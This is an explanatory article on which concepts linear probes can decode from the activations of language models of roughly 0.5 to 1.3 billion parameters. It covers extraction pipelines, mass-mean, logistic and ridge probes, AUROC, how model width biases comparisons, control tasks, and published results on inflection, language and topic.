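# Which concepts are linearly decodable in language models of about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters

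## Small language models, their activations and linear probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make this prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Simple tools can recover properties of the text from these activations, such as whether a review is favourable or which language a sentence is in. The simplest is a linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the entries of an activation.

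Researchers who want to probe a large model usually write and debug their extraction pipeline on a small one. The pipeline is the code that runs prompts through a model, saves activations and computes concept directions from them. A model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) runs on a laptop, while one with 70 billion needs several expensive accelerators. Suppose a researcher runs a few hundred true and a few hundred false statements through the pipeline, gets no error message, and finds that the two sets of activations overlap. The code may have a bug, such as saving activations from the wrong token or pairing labels with the wrong prompts, or the model may be too small to separate true from false. The output looks much the same either way, so the researcher can't easily tell whether to debug the code or switch to a larger model.

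Laboratory scientists commonly check a procedure with a positive control, a test whose correct result they know beforehand, so that a failure points to a fault in the procedure. For an extraction pipeline, the control is a concept that other people have already decoded from the same small model. If the pipeline cannot separate that concept, the first place to look for a fault is the code. The expected score is hard to predict because some concepts become decodable in much smaller models than others.

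### From a sentence to a saved activation

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four models that OpenAI released in 2019. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. The sentence "The film was a delight." becomes about six tokens. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector of 768 numbers, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

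From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The number of entries in it is the model's width, written d, so d = 768 here. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

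$$u = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = u + \mathrm{FeedForward}(u)$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, departs from this in a way that matters to extraction code. As Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, explain, its attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel. Both read $h^{\ell-1}$, and the halfway vector $u$ never exists. Code that saves activations from that halfway point will work on GPT-2 and break on Pythia, whereas the stream at the end of a layer exists in both.

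Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's vector is the only one that can depend on the whole sentence. Many studies therefore save that vector. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and works through Llama-2 and Pythia models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, for every layer. For n names, this gives one matrix per layer, with n rows and d columns. For the 39,585 places in their world dataset, each matrix would take about 120 megabytes in 32-bit numbers at GPT-2 small's width and about 1.3 gigabytes at the largest Llama-2 model's width of 8,192, which is another reason to debug on a small model.

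The choice of token can affect how well a probe works. For news headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got notably better predictions from a full stop appended to the headline than from the headline's own last token, and they suggest that the model gathers a summary of the sentence there. Some concepts apply to a single token rather than the whole text. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* includes both kinds among its examples of features: that a text is Python code, and that a particular token is the name of a variable holding a list. A pipeline that saves activations only at the prompt's last token would usually miss the variable.

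Researchers rarely write their own code to save activations. TransformerLens, an open-source library, can store any internal activation of the models it supports during a forward pass (one run of the text through the network). For the film sentence, the researcher might save the residual stream after layer 8 at the final full stop. This activation, $x$, is a list of 768 numbers. A sentiment probe has 768 weights $w$ and one constant $b$. Its score for the sentence is $w \cdot x + b$, which is the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight, plus the constant. If the score is 2.3 and the cut-off is zero, the probe labels the sentence positive.

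### Three ways to find the weights

Probing studies differ mostly in how they choose $w$. The mass-mean probe takes the least work. It averages the activations of each class in the training examples and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the mean activation of the positive examples and $\mu_0$ is that of the negative ones. The score of a new example is $\theta \cdot x$, and the natural cut-off is the score of the point midway between the two means. The method has nothing to tune, which makes errors in the code easier to find. However, it ignores how the entries vary within each class. If a few entries vary widely for reasons unrelated to the concept, they can dominate the score even when different weights would separate the classes well.

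Logistic regression looks for that better choice. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

so that the score of 2.3 above becomes a probability of 0.91. It then picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the training labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

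The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the problem often has no finite solution, because larger weights always improve the fit once the training classes are perfectly separable. Perfect separation is easy when d is large relative to the number of training examples, so only scores on held-out examples are meaningful.

Some labels are quantities, such as a latitude or a year of death. For these the usual probe is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to the label by least squares with the same kind of penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark stack the activations into a matrix $A$ and the labels into a matrix $Y$ (two columns for latitude and longitude, one for a date) and compute

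$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}Y$$

The predictions are then $A\hat{W}$. $\hat{W}$ has a closed form, so a laptop can compute it in moments at these widths. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation within the training set. For each candidate λ, they fit the probe with some of the data left out and test its predictions on that data, then keep the λ that predicts best.

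### Accuracy, AUROC and R²

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the cut-off and on the mix of classes. For example, if 80% of the examples are positive, a probe that labels every example positive has an accuracy of 0.8.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose three positive sentences score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three negative ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. The positive sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off at zero, the accuracy is 5/6. If a bug adds 3 to every score, all six sentences are classified as positive and accuracy drops to one half,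 but the AUROC stays at 0.89 because the order has not changed. An accuracy near chance with a high AUROC therefore suggests a misplaced cut-off. An AUROC far below 0.5, such as 0.05, usually means that the labels are swapped.

For quantities the common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean label. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and on held-out data a bad probe can score below zero.

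A concept is linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it on held-out examples better than the same probe does after training on shuffled labels. A researcher choosing a positive control needs a stricter standard. The working standard for "cleanly linear" is a held-out AUROC of at least 0.95, with a nonlinear probe scoring no more than 0.02 higher than the linear one. Both thresholds are conventions, and a score of 0.93 in one study may reflect noisier labels than a score of 0.96 in another. Many studies publish accuracy, which can be converted to AUROC only roughly. If two equally large classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 puts the class means about 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the best possible accuracy is about 88%. Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of 95% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99.

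A linear probe can do fairly well on a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly, so researchers compare it with a nonlinear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a small neural network of 256 hidden units. On world places in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.881 and the network 0.897. On headlines in the same model, the network did worse than the linear probe, at 0.467 against 0.564. A more flexible probe can in principle imitate a linear one, so a drop of that size probably means that the network overfitted its training examples. A nonlinear probe that does no better than a linear one is therefore good evidence of linearity only when it had enough training data.

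### The models

The small-model evidence comes mainly from three families: GPT-2, Pythia, and the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Parameters | Without embeddings | Layers | Width (d) | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 40 GB of text |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 40 GB of text |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 708M | 36 | 1,280 | 40 GB of text |
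| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 1.48B | 48 | 1,600 | 40 GB of text |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 300B tokens |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 300B tokens |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 300B tokens |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 1.21B | 24 | 2,048 | 300B tokens |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49B | 0.36B | 24 | 896 | 18T tokens |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54B | 1.31B | 28 | 1,536 | 18T tokens |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 0.44B | 28 | 1,024 | 36T tokens |
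| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 1.41B | 28 | 2,048 | 36T tokens |

The GPT-2 layer counts and widths come from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues. The paper lists the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and some later work repeats those numbers, but OpenAI later corrected them to those in the table. The paper gives the dataset's size in gigabytes. At roughly four bytes of English per token, one pass over it is about 10 billion tokens.

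*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2024) gives the layer counts for Qwen2.5 and its 18 trillion training tokens. Qwen2.5 kept the architecture of Qwen2, so the widths are taken from *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The parameter counts of the smaller model are from its hosting page, *Qwen2.5 0.5B*. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives 28 layers for both small Qwen3 models and 36 trillion training tokens for the whole series. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-0.6B-Base lists 0.44 billion parameters without embeddings, and Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-1.7B sets the width at 2,048. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) gives exact parameter counts for both Qwen3 models, which match the counts calculated from widths of 1,024 and 2,048.

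The column without embeddings leaves out the parameters in the tables that translate between tokens and vectors. Biderman and colleagues recommend this count as the measure of size for most analyses. Pythia-160M has almost a third more total parameters than GPT-2 small, but the two models have the same number outside their embeddings. A standard GPT-style model with L layers and width d has L(12d² + 13d) + 2d such parameters. This gives 85,056,000 for GPT-2 small, the same number that Biderman and colleagues report for Pythia-160M. Pythia's extra parameters are mostly a second token table, since Pythia keeps separate tables for input and output and GPT-2 uses one for both. GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M match in the same way. The models in each pair have the same width and the same number of parameters outside their embeddings, so neither can explain a difference in their probe scores.

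Biderman and colleagues built Pythia, a suite of language models of different sizes, so that others could study the effect of size. They trained every model on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size, for about 300 billion tokens. The rest of the recipe is nearly the same, though the learning rate was three times as high for the 160M model as for the 1.4B one. Size is therefore the obvious explanation when a score rises steadily across the suite. Biderman and colleagues also published 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for each model, so a researcher can check whether a small model fails at a concept throughout training or only learns it late.

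If a concept separates in Qwen3-0.6B but not in GPT-2 medium, the comparison doesn't show why. The two models have the same width and fairly close parameter counts without embeddings, but Qwen3-0.6B trained on thousands of times as much text as one pass over GPT-2's dataset, in 119 languages and dialects, with a vocabulary three times as large. Any of these differences could be responsible. Even different sizes within one family may not be comparable, because their training data can differ too. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens and Qwen2-1.5B on 7 trillion.

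From Pythia 410M to 1B, the width doubles to 2,048 while the number of layers falls from 24 to 16, so a probe on the larger model has twice as many weights to fit. Pythia 1.4B has the same width as the 1B model but eight more layers. This is the only step between the four Pythia sizes in the table that increases the size of the model without also increasing the size of the probe.

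## What a probe score shows, and how width distorts comparisons between sizes

A held-out AUROC of 0.97 means that some weighted sum of an activation's entries ranks new examples almost perfectly. It is easy to read more than that into the score. Four claims about a concept and an activation are worth separating:

- The information is present. Some function of the activation, however complicated, predicts the label.
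- The concept is linearly decodable.
- The concept is output-aligned. Applying the model's own output matrix at an intermediate layer makes it readable, without a trained probe.
- The model uses the information to compute its output.

Information can be present while any of the other three claims is false. Suppose one entry of the residual stream is +1 if a sentence's subject is plural and −1 if it is not, and a second entry encodes the verb's number in the same way. The label is whether subject and verb agree, which they do at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two entries gives the label exactly, and a small neural network would separate the classes perfectly. But if all four cases are equally common, both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the mass-mean direction is zero, and every weighted sum of the two entries has an AUROC of 0.5.

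Output alignment can fail for the simpler reason that the output matrix has no score for the probed concept. The matrix turns an activation into one score per vocabulary token, and training shapes those scores to predict the next token. After "The film was a delight", tokens such as a full stop should score high. A linear probe at "delight" may well detect that the current word is a noun, but none of the token scores represents that property.

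A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, then trained a linear probe to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probe got 71.2% of them right on held-out text, because the activations identify the word and the probe had memorised which tag went with it. ELMo cannot have used the tags, since Hewitt and Liang invented them after its training had ended. To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations, for instance by steering, and see how the output changes.

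### Training accuracy and random labels

Training accuracy supports none of the four claims, because a wide linear probe can often fit meaningless labels. Thomas Cover worked out how often in 1965. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, which means that every set of up to d of them is linearly independent. There are $2^n$ ways to divide the points into two classes. As Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, restate Cover's result, a hyperplane through the origin can produce this many of them:

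$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

Three points in a plane, for example, have eight divisions, of which a line through the origin can produce six. Dividing the count by $2^n$ gives the probability that random labels are separable:

$$P = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}(n-1,\tfrac12) \le d-1\right]$$

P is the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 2,000 examples, the expected number of heads is 999.5, with a standard deviation of about 22. At Qwen2.5-0.5B's width of 896, the limit of 895 heads is almost five standard deviations below the mean, so P is about two in a million. At a width of 1,024, which Pythia-410M and Qwen3-0.6B share, P is about 0.86. At 1,536 it is almost 1, so a modest difference in width can determine whether a probe fits noise perfectly.

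Even at a width of 896, a least-squares probe would fit about 82% of 2,000 random labels, although perfect separation is almost never possible. Many probing datasets are smaller. With 600 examples, every model in the previous section's table has more dimensions than there are examples, so a hyperplane can separate them however they are labelled.

Random labels go from rarely to almost always separable around d = n/2. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives the equivalent result that the expected maximum number of separable points is 2d. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that adding a constant to the probe does not change this threshold when the classes are balanced. Unequal classes lower it, so when 90% of the labels are positive, random labels become separable once d exceeds about 0.255n.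 With 2,000 examples, that is 510 dimensions, and all of these models have more. A real relation between activations and labels lowers the threshold further, so perfect training accuracy does not show whether the concept is strongly encoded or the vector is just wide.

Real activations may not be in general position. If they all lie in a subspace of r dimensions, then r replaces d in Cover's count, and Häberle and Bölcskei extend this to data spread over several such subspaces. If the activations are only close to a subspace, the count still uses d, because rescaling the axes doesn't change whether a separating hyperplane exists, as Candès and Sur point out. Directions in which the activations barely vary therefore count as much as any other, unless a penalty on the weights suppresses them.

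### Held-out accuracy and width

On held-out examples, by contrast, extra width tends to lower the score when the number of training examples is fixed. The mass-mean probe is simple enough to show why. Suppose the true means of two classes are a distance D apart, and within each class every entry varies around its mean with independent normal noise of standard deviation s. The probe estimates each mean from n examples.

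The estimated difference between the means then has an error of variance $2s^2/n$ in each entry. Over d entries, these errors add about $2ds^2/n$ to the squared length of the probe's direction. In a high-dimensional space the error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so it spreads out the scores within each class and contributes almost nothing to the distance between the classes. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the separation on new examples is about

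$$\Delta \approx \frac{D^2}{s\sqrt{D^2 + 2ds^2/n}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \Phi(\Delta/2)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Let D/s = 2 and n = 100. At a width of 896 the squared length of the direction, in units of $s^2$, is 4 from the true difference and about 18 from error. Accuracy is 0.67. At a width of 2,048 it is 0.62. With unlimited data it would be 0.84 at either width.

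| Width | Chance that 2,000 random labels are separable | Held-out accuracy, 100 examples per class | Held-out accuracy, 1,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | practically 0 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 896 | practically 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1,536 | practically 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 2,048 | practically 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The last two columns assume D/s = 2 throughout. A researcher who compared Pythia-410M with Pythia-1B on 100 examples per class would see accuracy drop from 0.66 to 0.62, although the concept is equally distinct in both models. D/s would have to rise from 2 to about 2.35 to keep accuracy at 0.66. Accuracy can therefore stay flat across the suite even if concepts become more distinct with size. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width, so comparing them avoids this problem.

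The formula assumes that the noise is equally large in every direction and the same in both classes, the examples are independent, the cut-off lies midway between the class means, and D/s doesn't depend on the width. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If equally strong noise fills only k directions, and the true difference lies among them, then k replaces d and width beyond k doesn't lower the score. The table therefore indicates the direction of the bias, but the size of the bias in a real pair of models could be quite different. Penalised logistic regression also follows a different formula.

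The easiest way to find out is to refit the probe on several sample sizes $n$. Each measured AUROC converts to $\Delta$ as $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$. Under the same assumptions, $1/\Delta^2$ is linear in $1/n$, and the intercept is its value for unlimited data. If the larger model's score is still rising steeply at the largest $n$, comparing it with the smaller model's score at that $n$ is premature.

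### Controls, and the explanations they rule out

A probe that has only fitted noise will fail on held-out data, provided the held-out examples are new. While building a benchmark of 17 concepts, Agarwal (2026, *POOLBENCH*) removed 87 passages whose exact text appeared in both the training and test splits. Researchers also often make a negative example by editing a positive one, and these near-copies should stay on the same side of the split.

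Shuffling the training labels and refitting the probe, perhaps a hundred times, shows how high it can score by chance. With 100 held-out examples per class, the AUROC of a probe that has learned nothing has a standard deviation of about 0.04 around 0.5. The test is more useful if every shuffle repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The best of 24 layers could score about 0.58 on noise if the layers were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

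A plain shuffle also breaks any link between the label and incidental properties such as the length or position of the text, so it can't reveal whether a probe relies on them. Shuffling labels only among examples that share such a property can reveal this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information besides position. Researchers can apply the same control to any property they can group by, such as prompt template or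 text source.

Hewitt and Liang tested for memorisation with a control task in which each word is given a random tag, so a probe can predict the tags only by memorising the one for each word. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech, with a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may come only from memorising words better. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% but reduced real accuracy by only 0.1 points.

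Ranking activations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher in the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer. Comparisons between models of different widths need the same caution, because a wider activation gives the probe more weights for memorising words.

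*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe based on prompting predicted 74.48% of the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about the random tags, so that the control score reflects only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure takes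 the probe's complexity into account directly and doesn't require control tasks to tune the probe. For a linear probe on a two-class concept, a control task is still an easy check, but low selectivity is a reason to look further and isn't conclusive.

Probing an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of a trained model's probe score is possible without training. The untrained model's activations still depend on the tokens, so a probe can recognise words in them and may score far above 0.5. Only the amount by which the trained model's score exceeds this baseline is evidence of learning. Both models have the same width, so their probes have the same number of weights.

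A bag-of-words baseline is a logistic regression on word counts that doesn't use the language model. If it matches the probe, vocabulary alone is enough to explain the result. This check is useful for some of the easiest concepts in Agarwal's benchmark. The examples of academic tone are abstracts of scientific papers, and the negatives are Reddit posts. The bureaucratic passages come from American bills, and their negatives come from Yelp reviews. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using activations averaged over the passage, reached an AUROC of 0.9998 for academic tone, and a bag-of-words baseline would probably come close.

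Projecting every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe removes differences in probe size. With 100 dimensions, for example, a linear probe can practically never separate 2,000 randomly labeled examples, whatever the model's original width. But a random projection discards part of the distance between the classes along with the noise. In the earlier example with 100 examples per class, reducing the 2,048-wide model to 896 random dimensions would make the comparison less fair, because its accuracy would fall from 0.62 to about 0.58 while a model of width 896 would stay at 0.67. Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, usually keep more of the signal, but they can miss a concept that accounts for little of the variation. They have to be computed from the training examples only.

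The last check, the comparison with a nonlinear probe, rules out concepts that are encoded mostly nonlinearly, as in the agreement example with two entries.

### Hard concepts and token averaging in PoolBench

Agarwal applied this last check to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which are roughly ten times the size of the models considered here. In PoolBench, a concept passes if the linear probe comes within 0.02 AUROC of a two-layer neural network, which is also the margin in the working standard for "cleanly linear". A separate rule for excluding concepts from the statistical ranking uses a limit of 0.03. The margin means little without a minimum score, because a concept also passes when both probes score 0.5, which is chance level.

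Five concepts failed with both probes: causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation density. Agarwal describes them as syntactic and near chance, and concludes that the models don't represent them in a readable form at the layers tested. The neural network did worse than the linear probe on all five, by 0.008 to 0.18, which seems inconsistent with legal formality and negation density also being on the list of concepts flagged as nonlinear. If Agarwal's conclusion is right, a researcher has no reason to expect these concepts to separate in a model of half a billion parameters, and failing to decode them there wouldn't be evidence of a bug or that the model is too small.

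Averaged over models and methods, causation scored 0.39, and hedging, contrast and legal formality scored about 0.41. The 95% margin for a single fold is about 0.03, so these scores are clearly below chance, meaning the probes ranked the examples in the wrong order more often than not. The dataset's pairing of examples could explain this. For all five concepts, the negatives are the positive passages with the relevant words removed or replaced. If cross-validation puts a passage in the training set and its edited version in the test set, the probe learns to associate the subject matter with one label and is then tested on the same subject matter with the other label. This would overwhelm a weak signal from a few changed words. The below-chance scores are therefore evidence about the split at least as much as about the models.

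PoolBench's main purpose was to compare ways of reducing a passage, in most cases 300 to 500 tokens long, to a single activation. Averaging the activations of all tokens gave a mean AUROC of 0.7700 over the 17 concepts and three models, against 0.7640 for the last token alone. The highest score, 0.7799, came from cutting the passage into four chunks, averaging within each and then averaging the four results. The method of finding the direction made a bigger difference in one case. A variant of representation engineering, another way of computing concept directions, averaged only 0.5908 across all pooling rules, compared with 0.7373 for the mass-mean direction and 0.7313 for logistic regression.

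Averaging activations over all tokens should help when a concept affects the whole passage, as tone does, because most tokens reflect the concept and the unrelated variation partly cancels. It should hurt when only a few words express the concept, since each token in a 400-token passage contributes 1/400 of the average. The last token's activation seems to retain more of the passage in some models than in others. It scored higher than the all-token average on Llama (0.7768 against 0.7673) and lower on Mistral (0.7509 against 0.7676).

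The lead of the four-chunk method is harder to explain. With four equal chunks, the average of the chunk averages equals the average of all tokens. Rounding makes the last chunk slightly shorter, but in a passage of 300 tokens or more this changes no token's weight by more than about 3%, so the method should score almost the same as averaging all tokens. Two other rules in the benchmark are both defined as taking the first token, yet one scored 0.50 and the other 0.66. At least some of the code seems to differ from the written definitions, so small differences between pooling rules in this benchmark are weak evidence that one rule is better.

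Larger differences are more informative. Conditionality, the use of "if" and similar constructions, scored 0.42 on Llama with all tokens averaged, 0.59 with the last sixteen averaged, 0.75 with the last four averaged, and 0.69 at the last token alone. Anyone who had saved only the full average would have classed conditionality as unreadable.

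## Word forms, language and topic: concepts decodable below 0.5 billion parameters

Averaging activations over a whole passage hid conditionality because only a few words express it. Inflection, a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, doesn't have this problem because it is a property of a single word, and a probe can decode it from that word's activation.

### Inflection and word identity

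Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for inflection and for the lemma, the dictionary form that "walks" and "walked" share. Their English data has 54,816 words in context, with eight inflection classes and 7,848 lemmas. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of the words' last tokens. The table gives the share of test words in each class that the classifier labelled correctly, averaged over all layers. The last row averages the classes, weighted by their number of test words.

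| Inflection | Test words | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 1,247 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| Singular noun | 3,587 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| Base verb | 1,833 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| Past-tense verb | 1,003 | 0.956 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Plain adjective | 1,785 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Comparative | 76 | 0.840 | 0.826 | 0.813 | 0.802 |
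| Third-person verb | 249 | 0.828 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.856 |
| Superlative | 52 | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.688 |
| All classes | 9,832 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.944 |

The overall score is the same for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, although XL has twelve times as many parameters. Using wider probes does little harm here because there are tens of thousands of training words. The study includes no small Pythia model. The smallest has 6.9 billion parameters and scores 0.969.

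The low-scoring classes are also the rare ones. Superlatives make up 0.5% of the data, and with 52 test words the standard error is about 0.06, larger than any difference between the GPT-2 models in that row. Scarce training examples probably explain part of the low score, but Pythia-6.9B reached 0.907 on the same words. Third-person verbs are also hard to identify from their ending alone, since a word like "walks" can be a verb or a plural noun. BERT Base, a 2018 Google model about as large as GPT-2 small, scored 0.960 on these verbs, compared with 0.828 for GPT-2 small. This may be because BERT attends to the words on both sides while GPT-2 attends only to earlier ones, but the two models also differ in tokenizer and training data.

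On GPT-2 large, a small neural network is only slightly more accurate overall than the linear classifier (0.957 against 0.953 weighted accuracy), though it scores 0.05 to 0.06 higher on the three rare classes. The published neural-network scores for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL are identical in all eight classes, which looks like a copying error, so GPT-2 large is the safer comparison.

The training language can matter more than size. Li and Subramani also probed Goldfish, a set of models each trained on a single language. Probes on the French model, which has about 125 million parameters, reach a weighted accuracy of 0.961 on six French inflection classes, compared with 0.939 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.955 for Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher who sees poor separation of French word forms in a small Qwen model could therefore get a better score from a smaller model trained only on French.

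Probes decode inflection about equally well at every layer of Li and Subramani's models, so someone testing code can skip the search for the right layer. In contrast, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found the steps of traditional language processing localized in different regions of BERT.

Probes predict a word's lemma best in early layers and less well with depth, presumably because the residual stream starts as the token's own vector and gradually gains information about what comes next. Averaged over layers, the linear classifier identified the correct lemma for 63% of nouns and 79% of verbs on GPT-2 small, and for 71% and 83% on GPT-2 XL. These scores are high given the thousands of possible lemmas, but selectivity was near zero. A lemma is an arbitrary label attached to a word, so a probe that can learn lemmas can learn random labels almost as easily.

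Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, but the support for this varies by language. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the neural network scored higher than the linear classifier on English nouns (0.747 against 0.652) but lower on Chinese nouns (0.748 against 0.810).

They also found that a single principal component accounts for at least 90% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 small, while the first layer needs 402 components to reach that level. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the same single dominant component in its middle layer. Inflection probes remain accurate in these middle layers, so they must be using directions that contribute very little variance. Compressing the activations before probing, by keeping only enough components to cover 90% of the variance, would reduce each word to one number and could lose the inflection altogether.

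### Language and topic at a width of 128

The language and topic of a text affect most of its words, so averaging over the text suits them. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether very narrow models preserve such categories. They distilled Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024, into five student models. Each student learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas an ordinary model learns only from the token that actually came next. All five students have 24 layers, like the teacher. The narrowest has a width of 128 and about 18 million parameters, roughly 13 million of them in the token tables.

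For each of six categories, Sarkar and Deka collected 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative texts from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They averaged the layer-12 activations over each text, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

| Category | Student, d = 128 | Student, d = 768 | Student, d = 1,024 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
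| French | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Legal text | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Medical text | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| Sports | 94.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| Contains code | 86.9 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Question | 75.0 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 74.0 |

The mean absolute change in accuracy between the teacher and the narrowest student was 1.27 percentage points. The gains and losses cancel, so mean accuracy over the six categories is 91.6% in both models. Under the normal approximation, accuracy on the four best categories corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99 or more, even at a width of 128. Sarkar and Deka did not fit a nonlinear probe, so the other half of the working standard for "cleanly linear" is untested.

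Code and questions are not perfectly decodable in the teacher either, with AUROCs of roughly 0.92 and 0.82. Sarkar and Deka attribute the low score for questions to ambiguity, saying that interrogative syntax depends on subtle patterns in a few tokens. Averaging probably dilutes these patterns further. The code result is more puzzling, since code looks very unlike prose. The paper does not explain how the texts were labelled, so some texts labelled as code may be mostly prose. Neither category is a good positive control in this form.

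Sarkar and Deka interpret the gain on code and the loss on sports as a sign that the narrow student reallocates its capacity, but there are simpler explanations. With 800 test texts, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The probe on the narrow student also has an eighth as many weights to fit from the same 3,200 training texts, which should improve its accuracy on held-out data.

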